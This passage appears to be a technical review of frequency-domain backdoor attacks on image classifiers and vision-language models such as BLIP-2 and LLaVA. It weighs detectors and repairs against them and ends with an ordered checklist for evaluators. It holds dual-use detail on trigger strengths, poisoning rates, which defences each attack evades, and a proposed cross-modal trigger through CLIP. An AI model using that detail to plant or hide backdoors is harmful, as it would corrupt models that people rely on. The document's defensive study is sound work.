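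LLaVA's low score on COCO is harder to interpret. Prodhan and colleagues suggest the reason is that COCO's pictures and captions are more varied. The variety of the pictures can't be the main reason, because LLaVA did much better on VQAv2 and OK-VQA, which also use COCO photographs. The researchers used a different training set for the question-answering models, and that or the task itself may matter more.

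FreqDoor has no advantage in ASR over a visible patch. BadNets reached 99.2% with BLIP-2 on COCO and damaged the captions less than FreqDoor did. Blend reached 100%, but left almost nothing of the normal caption. FreqDoor's trigger is harder to see than a patch, but its PSNR of about 27.7 dB means it changes the picture far more than FTrojan does.

FreqDoor's main limitation is that the attacker controls training and poisons 40% of the data, eight times FTrojan's usual rate. Prodhan and colleagues report no lower rates, so the attack may not work for someone who can only add a few pictures to a dataset. They also don't report how often the backdoored models insert the attacker's text when there is no trigger. This omission matters because their table gives such figures on COCO for two other attacks, 32.8% for BadNets and 69.4% for another poisoning attack.

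JPEG compression lowered ASR to between 51.6% and 64.0% in all three models. With Gaussian blur, ASR was between 57.6% and 75.9% in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP but below 10% in LLaVA. The LLaVA result is surprising because Prodhan and colleagues describe the backdoor as mainly sensitive to low frequencies, which mild blurring hardly changes. The blur may have been strong, or the backdoor in LLaVA may be triggered only when the low-frequency change comes with some finer detail.

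An attacker who controls only data can use FTrojan on these models. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) used it to poison 10% of the examples on which they adapted three larger vision-language models, InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL. Their main ASR results are for another attack, Blend, which reached 86% to 96% on science questions. A detector based on how the adapted models distribute their attention found 78% to 89% of the examples poisoned with FTrojan. This shows that the models had learned to process triggered pictures differently, but not how often they gave the attacker's answer.

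### What "frequency" means in other data

In all these experiments, including those on medical images, "frequency" means cycles per pixel across a picture. FIBA's results on skin photographs and kidney scans therefore extend the method to new subject matter but not to a new kind of signal. FIBA also worked on everyday photographs in Hammoud and Ghanem's experiments, although they used a strong version of the trigger, with a PSNR of 19.4 dB on CIFAR-10.

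The speech attack by Xiong and colleagues doesn't show that any image trigger would work in sound. Their trigger delays sound that is already present, while FTrojan's adds a wave to the image, and the two networks have nothing in common. The triggers have similar frequencies when measured per sample and per pixel, but that doesn't establish a connection between them. The speech trigger's delay, about 190 samples in 12 milliseconds, implies a recording rate of about 16,000 samples per second. At that rate, its frequency of 4,000 Hz is 0.25 cycles per sample, close to the 0.234 cycles per pixel of FTrojan's middle-frequency pattern.

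Wu, Zhang and colleagues studied response frequency in language models using ordinary words and sentences as triggers, so their work is not an example of a frequency trigger in text.

### One trigger for two kinds of data

To show that a single trigger works across data types, a researcher would need to poison only one type of training data for a network that accepts both, then test the trigger on the other type without retraining. None of the experiments described here does this. FreqDoor changes only pictures. In *TCAP*, Liu and colleagues test picture triggers and text triggers, such as the prefix "Hello!", but treat them as separate attacks, each with its own poisoned data.

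Spectrograms would allow a fairly simple test of whether the trigger works on data other than photographs. A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time along one axis and pitch along the other, so an image classifier can process it. One could add FTrojan's pattern to some of the photographs in a training set of photographs and spectrograms, train a classifier on that set, and measure ASR on spectrograms with the same pattern. A high ASR would show that the trigger works on both kinds of data, but only in picture form. For the attack to work through a microphone, a real sound would also have to produce a spectrogram that contains the pattern.

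Text has no spatial frequencies, so a frequency trigger could reach it only through a shared representation. CLIP provides one, because its image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ both produce lists of numbers that people can compare directly. For an image trigger $\delta$, the average change in representation is

$$d=\overline{f(x+\delta)-f(x)}$$

The researcher would train a small classifier on CLIP's image representations, with the trigger in some of the images, and leave both encoders unchanged. They would then search for a short addition to a caption that changes $g$ by approximately $d$, and test whether it makes the classifier assign captions of other classes to the target class.

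The classifier would first have to label ordinary captions correctly, since CLIP may place pictures and text in somewhat different regions of the shared space. The added words must not describe the target class, because even a classifier without a backdoor should label a caption that mentions a banana as "banana". The same words should not produce the target label on a classifier trained without poisoned images, and other additions that change the representation by the same amount in different directions should not produce it on the backdoored one. If the attack passed these tests, the image and text triggers would share a direction in CLIP's representation, but the text trigger would not have a frequency spectrum like the image trigger's.

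## Detecting poisoned images and repairing the model

A defender who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run most of the tests described so far. They can still inspect the training data, the trained network or both. Designers of frequency-domain attacks often report that their attacks evade such inspections, but those results depend heavily on which defence they tried and how well they ran it.

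### A detector trained on simulated triggers

Zeng and colleagues built a detector that uses only an image's DCT spectrum and relies on the high-frequency traces they had found in earlier triggers. A patch leaves these traces because a change confined to a few pixels contains nearly all frequencies. For example, changing one pixel of a 32×32 image by 100 brightness levels adds a squared change of 10,000, which the DCT spreads over 1,024 coefficients, averaging about 10 each. That is enough to stand out at the highest frequencies, where photographs have little energy.

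Their explanation for Blend, that overlaying unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike, needs a qualification. Let $D_x$ and $D_k$ be the mean squared differences between neighbouring pixels in the carrier and the trigger picture. If the pictures are unrelated, the blended image has an average of

$$(1-\alpha)^2D_x+\alpha^2D_k$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and two equally detailed pictures, this is $0.68D_x$, so blending makes the image smoother. The blend has more fine detail than the original image only if $D_k$ is more than nine times $D_x$. A cartoon with hard outlines, like the Hello Kitty picture in their tests, may have that much detail at the highest frequencies, but an ordinary photograph usually won't.

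Zeng and colleagues trained their detector without any real triggers. They made altered copies of clean images using five kinds of change: a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, and a faint overlay of another image. They then trained a small classifier to tell the spectra of clean and altered images apart. For CIFAR-10 they needed a CNN with six convolutional layers, because a linear classifier detected only 28% of BadNets images. A linear classifier was enough for 224×224 photographs, which have many more high-frequency coefficients.

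The average detection rate was 98.5% over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on spectra caught 90.5% of BadNets images, while one trained on pixels caught 1.4%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The DCT is reversible and adds no information, but it gathers the trigger's traces in one part of the spectrum, where a small network can easily find them.

The paper says the detector needs no prior knowledge of the attack. This slightly overstates the case, because the white rectangles resemble BadNets and the overlays resemble Blend. None of the five changes resembles the regular colour pattern of FTrojan or the amplitude mixing of FIBA, and the experiments included neither attack.

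### False alarms in a realistic dataset

Half of the images in each test set were poisoned, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be on real data. With equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. The false-alarm rate is therefore

$$\text{false alarms}=1+\text{detection rate}-2\times\text{accuracy}$$

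For one of the CIFAR-10 triggers, accuracy was 98.85% and the detection rate was 99.99%, which implies a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. The rate is the same for the other CIFAR-10 triggers, as expected if the clean images were the same.

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of the 50,000 training images. The detector flags practically all 500 poisoned images and about 1,130 clean ones, so only about 30% of the flagged images are poisoned. That share would be about 70% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 4% at a rate of 0.1%. Losing 2.3% of the clean images may not matter much when cleaning a training set, but at test time the same error rate means refusing about one legitimate image in 44.

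False alarms increase sharply when the detector is applied to another dataset. The next table gives rates calculated in the same way. TSRD is a set of Chinese traffic signs. For fine-tuning, Zeng and colleagues used 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered copies.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fine-tuned | False alarms (%) | BadNets detected (%) | Blend detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
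| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | No | 2.3 | 90.5 | 96.3 |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | No | 12.1 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | No | 63.2 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Yes | 17.1 | 96.0 | 45.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | No | 75.7 | 98.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | Yes | 24.8 | 89.8 | 92.0 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | No | 70.9 | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| GTSRB | TSRD | Yes | 33.1 | 87.1 | 98.9 |
| Both | TSRD | No | 61.3 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
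| Both | TSRD | Yes | 29.2 | 89.8 | 98.5 |

A CIFAR-10 detector applied to German traffic signs catches almost every poisoned image, but mainly because it flags most images, clean or poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only 1.6% of the images it flags would be poisoned, barely better than picking images at random. Fine-tuning the detector helps a great deal, but with a false-alarm rate of 17%, more than 90% of the flagged images would still be clean.

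Blend is an exception on the German signs, where fine-tuning cut its detection rate from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the two datasets and note that it disappeared on the Chinese signs. Chance may also have played a part. If the five kinds of change were equally common, the fine-tuning set contained only about 20 overlays, and a different 20 might have given another result.

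They also suggest that a larger training set makes the detector transfer better. Training on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB together reduced false alarms on the Chinese signs before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 alone had the fewest.

### Smooth triggers

The detector was much less effective against the low-frequency triggers that Zeng and colleagues designed to avoid it. On German traffic signs, it caught only 55% of images with the optimised smooth trigger.

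Adding smooth triggers to the detector's training data helped, but the choice of trigger mattered. On CIFAR-10, a detector fine-tuned on a pattern made by blurring a picture detected that pattern with 95.7% accuracy but missed other blurred patterns and the optimised trigger. Fine-tuning on the optimised trigger worked better. Accuracy on that trigger was 82.5%, and the detector caught an average of 89.4% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen. The optimised trigger's spectrum was closest to that of clean images, so a boundary that separates the two probably also separates clean images from most other smooth triggers.

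On the traffic signs, the improved detector caught 85.5% of images with the optimised trigger. Rejecting flagged images at test time cut ASR from 97.9% to 13.3%. Also using the detector to clean the training set lowered ASR only slightly more, to 13.0%. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training data, and missing 14.5% of those images leaves poisoned images equal to about 1.4% of the original set, which was probably enough to plant the backdoor again. A seemingly high detection rate can therefore do little good if the detector is used only to clean the training data.

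*Dont FREAK Out* showed that spectral detectors can also catch FTrojan. Its detector wrongly flags 4.3% of clean images, so about 55% of the images it flags would be poisoned at FTrojan's usual poisoning rate of 5%, and about 19% at a rate of 1%. More recently, Yin and colleagues reported that a frequency-based detector scored 99.98% on traffic signs and 98.76% on animal pictures against FIBA. But they seem to have used a much stronger version of FIBA than its designers did, so the published version may be harder to detect.

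### Looking for a backdoor inside the network

If the training data is unavailable, the defender has to examine the network or its behaviour. Four methods appear often in tests of frequency-domain attacks.

Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target. The method can then retrain the network on images that carry the reconstructed patch but keep their correct labels. It assumes that the trigger covers only a small part of the image, whereas FTrojan's trigger covers all of it.

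STRIP tests one image at a time by superimposing other pictures on it. The predicted class of an ordinary image should change from one mixture to the next, but a strong trigger should keep forcing the target class, so STRIP flags images whose predictions vary unusually little. The test works only if the trigger survives the mixing. Averaging two pictures would reduce FTrojan's coefficient change from 30 to 15, which is around the level where its backdoor should start to fail by the earlier estimate. Detail in the second picture would also interfere with the change.

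Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons of its own. Channel pruning (CLP) needs no images at all. From the weights, it calculates an upper limit on how strongly each channel, the output of one learned filter, can react to a change in the image:

$$\lVert z_k(x')-z_k(x)\rVert\le\sigma_k\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

Here $z_k$ is the output of channel $k$. The method removes channels with an unusually large $\sigma_k$, on the assumption that a few very sensitive channels carry the backdoor.

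Spreading a trigger over many pixels breaks the assumption that it is a compact patch. It doesn't necessarily spread the backdoor over many neurons, since a single filter could detect FTrojan's checkerboard across the whole image. Attackers often say that a spread-out trigger defeats all such methods, but their argument is stronger against methods that look for a compact patch than against those that look for a few backdoor neurons.

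### Results for FTrojan and the attack by Rao and colleagues

Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan against five defences in 2022, including Neural Cleanse, which flags a network as suspicious when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The backdoored networks scored 1.62 on traffic signs and 1.85 on CIFAR-10, so neither was flagged. Clean networks scored lower, at 1.33 and 1.25, but with one network of each kind, it's impossible to tell whether the difference is a weak sign of the backdoor or ordinary variation.

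STRIP missed 98.0% of triggered traffic signs and flagged 4.1% of clean ones, so it did worse than random flagging. On CIFAR-10, it caught 22.6% of triggered images and flagged 11.0% of clean ones. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find any that push every image towards one class, found nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger affects many neurons, but they didn't measure this.

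Two other defences try to remove the backdoor's effect. NAD fine-tunes the network on a few clean images, using a second network as a guide. Februus finds the region of an image that most influences the prediction, cuts it out and fills the gap with generated content.

| Defence and dataset | BA before (%) | BA after (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD, GTSRB | 96.5 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
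| NAD, CIFAR-10 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Februus, GTSRB | 97.6 | 22.2 | 88.6 | 72.8 |
| Februus, CIFAR-10 | 86.4 | 10.6 | 99.6 | 76.7 |

NAD clearly failed. The Februus results are less clear, because a BA of 10.6% is about chance level for ten classes. The repaired images retained little information the classifier could use, so the remaining ASR could largely reflect a bias towards the target class rather than the trigger. Running Februus on untriggered images and counting how many the network assigns to that class would settle this.

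Rao and colleagues tested their target-class attack against defences in 2024. Accuracy on clean images never exceeded ASR during fine-pruning, and STRIP gave triggered and clean images similar scores. They also ran Neural Cleanse, channel pruning and DBD, which first trains the network's feature layers without labels so that those layers can't connect the trigger to the target class. Each cell gives BA followed by ASR after the defence, in per cent.

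| Attack | DBD | Neural Cleanse | Channel pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 60.7 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.3 | 83.8 / 98.9 |
| Blend | 69.9 / 99.7 | 93.5 / 99.9 | 91.3 / 99.7 |
| WaNet | 80.9 / 6.6 | 91.8 / 7.5 | 81.9 / 78.4 |
| ISSBA | 63.5 / 99.5 | 91.0 / 0.6 | 91.4 / 68.1 |
| Rao and colleagues' attack | 70.3 / 100 | 94.3 / 91.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 |

The Neural Cleanse column doesn't fit the usual explanation. Neural Cleanse almost eliminated WaNet and ISSBA, which both spread their changes across the image, while the attack by Rao and colleagues survived despite probably putting most of its energy near one corner, as calculated earlier. Retraining on correctly labelled images may have removed the WaNet and ISSBA backdoors even if the reconstructed patch looked nothing like the trigger. Retraining on the same images without the patch would test this.

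Yin and colleagues provide further evidence against the usual explanation. Both Neural Cleanse and activation clustering could detect their 3S attack, which alters selected DCT frequencies. Activation clustering checks whether the images of one class form two groups in the network's internal representation. Yin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't control training would find this method extremely hard to avoid.

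The DBD column is weak evidence about that defence. BA fell from about 94% without a defence to between 61% and 81% with DBD, which suggests that training went badly.

### Quiet in the pixels, conspicuous in the network

An attack that escapes one defence may still leave obvious traces elsewhere. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks left in the pixels, the network's internal representations (features) and its weights. The ten did not include FTrojan or FIBA, but they did include WaNet and BppAttack, which also make changes that are hard to see.

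For representations, one of their measures is the silhouette score, which is near 1 when clean and poisoned images form separate clusters and near 0 when the clusters overlap. For the network's channels, they used three measures:

- Trigger-activated change (TAC) is how much a channel's output changes when the trigger is added.
- UCLC is the upper limit on a channel's sensitivity that channel pruning uses.
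- TUP combines the two, to find channels that respond to the trigger and can also strongly influence the output:

$$\mathrm{TUP}_k=\frac{\mathrm{TAC}_k\text{ in the backdoored network}}{\mathrm{TAC}_k\text{ in a clean network}}\times\mathrm{UCLC}_k$$

The next table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. The TAC values are for the most responsive channel in the last convolutional layer, and the TUP values are averages over that layer. Grond is a clean-label attack designed to leave fewer traces in the weights.

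| Attack | PSNR (dB) | Silhouette score | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 40.5 | 0.500 | 8.5 | 21.0 |
| WaNet | 31.5 | 0.382 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Grond | 30.7 | 0.435 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| BadNets | 25.8 | 0.507 | 3.9 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 21.0 | 0.473 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

BppAttack changes the pixels least, with about the same PSNR as FTrojan, but has the highest TUP of the five. Blend changes them most and has a low TUP. Part of this contrast arises because TUP divides by the trigger's effect on a clean network, which is small for a faint trigger. But TAC, which involves no such division, is also nearly three times as high for BppAttack as for Blend.

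Across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, the measures of pixel changes mostly agreed with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 within each dataset. Their average correlation was −0.09 with the measures of representations and −0.28 with those of weights. So the faintness of a trigger is almost no help in predicting how visible the backdoor is in the representations, and if anything, fainter triggers leave larger traces in the weights.

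The same is plausible for FTrojan. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, its change to a CIFAR-10 image has a norm of about 0.485, while Blend's was 4.92 in this study. A network therefore has to be roughly ten times as sensitive to FTrojan's pattern as to Blend's to switch class in response. An evaluator would have to measure whether that sensitivity is concentrated in a few channels, where pruning could find it.

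Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences and found that each tended to work best against attacks that leave large traces of the kind it checks for. They warn that a failed defence doesn't prove an attack leaves no traces. A small trace doesn't always mean that a backdoor is well hidden either, because a backdoor that barely works also leaves little to find, so they recommend reporting ASR beside every measure.

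### Newer defences

*Lilith* has the broadest recent test of defences against an attack designed to generalise. Three detectors did little better than chance at recognising images with the attack's varied triggers, and STRIP and a detector that looks for outliers in the network's representations did not separate them well from clean images either. Several methods that reshape the representations, including DBD and FST (fine-tuning that deliberately shifts the features), worked better than methods that clean the input images. They often reduced accuracy more, but the paper shows the results only as a graph, so the trade-off is hard to judge.

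This fits the paper's account of why the triggers generalise. If many patterns work because they lead to similar representations, removing one pattern from the input leaves the others working, while changing the representations can disable them together. The DBD result conflicts with Rao and colleagues' result, but their DBD networks were so inaccurate that *Lilith*'s result probably deserves more weight.

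*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that other patterns still activated the backdoor after standard defences had reduced the original trigger's attack success rate to chance, which is another reason to be careful about repairs. The paper found these patterns by searching for small changes that push the representation in the same direction as the original trigger. The search optimised each pattern for a single image and network, so some may be ordinary adversarial perturbations that would fool a clean network too. Running the same search on a clean network, with the same limit on the size of the change, would show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

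*TCAP* tests an attention-based detector for vision-language models directly on FTrojan. Liu and colleagues measured where each of their three poisoned models attended when it started to answer. In a few attention heads, mostly in the later layers, poisoned examples produced an unusual balance of attention between the system instructions, the picture and the user's question. The detector finds the heads in which the examples separate most clearly into groups, and combines those heads' votes.

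Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned examples it finds with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, was between 83% and 88% for FTrojan. An earlier detector, BYE, scored between 9% and 17%. BYE looks for attention concentrated on a small part of the picture, so FTrojan violates its assumption, as it does Neural Cleanse's.

TCAP's results imply false-alarm rates of 1.0% to 1.4%. If the same rates held when only 1% of the examples were poisoned, between 38% and 45% of the flagged examples would be poisoned, compared with 87% to 90% in the experiment, where 10% of the examples were poisoned. The poisoned examples that TCAP missed made up 1.1% to 2.2% of the training data. Liu and colleagues don't report FTrojan's ASR after retraining on the cleaned data. For Blend on Qwen3-VL, ASR was still 15.6% after retraining, even though the detector had missed only 7% of the poisoned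 examples. FTrojan's backdoor may therefore partly survive the cleaning.

*Lite-BD* (2026) describes a frequency-band defence for individual test images. If an initial clean-up doesn't change the predicted class, the method filters the image one band at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. A change suggests that the trigger was in that band. This suits a trigger confined to one band, but FTrojan changes two widely separated frequencies, so removing one might leave enough of the trigger to work. Filtering can also change the prediction for a clean image, so the evaluator should count how often that happens.

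### An order for the checks

An evaluator should first run each check on data or networks with a deliberately planted backdoor, and on clean ones. Without these controls, a check that finds nothing may simply not work. The following order starts with the cheapest checks:

1. **Average the spectra of each class.** This may expose a fixed trigger without any training.
2. **Run a spectral detector on the training images.** Measure its false alarms on clean images from the same source, and calculate what share of the flagged images would be poisoned at several poisoning rates.
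3. **Train a network on the suspect data and examine its representations.** Look for classes that split into two groups, and inspect images from the smaller group.
4. **Examine the weights and try to reconstruct a trigger.** Compare the results with several clean networks of the same architecture, since scores such as those from Neural Cleanse vary between networks.
5. **Repair the network and test it again.** Report BA and ASR together, using the original trigger, a stronger one, and altered versions. For a suspect network with an unknown trigger, use the planted backdoors to judge the repair.

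The first check can be surprisingly powerful. Suppose that a share $q$ of the $n$ images in a class carry a trigger that adds $\delta$ to a coefficient, and that this coefficient has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in clean images. The class average then moves by about

$$\frac{q\,\delta\sqrt n}{\sigma}$$

standard errors. If FTrojan poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, using images from other classes, a third of the 7,500 images labelled as the target class carry the trigger. With $\delta=30$ and an assumed $\sigma$ of 5, the average moves by about 170 standard errors. With only 50 poisoned images it moves by about 4, which is hard to distinguish from chance when one checks about 30,000 averages.

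FTrojan's frequencies suit this test because mirroring an image reverses the sign of both coefficients. Subjects in photographs are about as likely to face left as right, so the average over clean images should be close to zero. Low-frequency coefficients are harder to judge because clean classes also differ in colour and layout. FIBA's added waves would mostly cancel in the average, so for that attack the evaluator should compare average amplitudes and colours instead.

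If every check is negative, the evaluator can rule out only backdoors like those the checks found in the controls. If the checks caught all 20 planted FTrojan backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1%, for example, the chance of missing another one made the same way is below 14%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to a fainter FTrojan trigger, a lower poisoning rate or a smooth low-frequency trigger, each of which needs its own controls.
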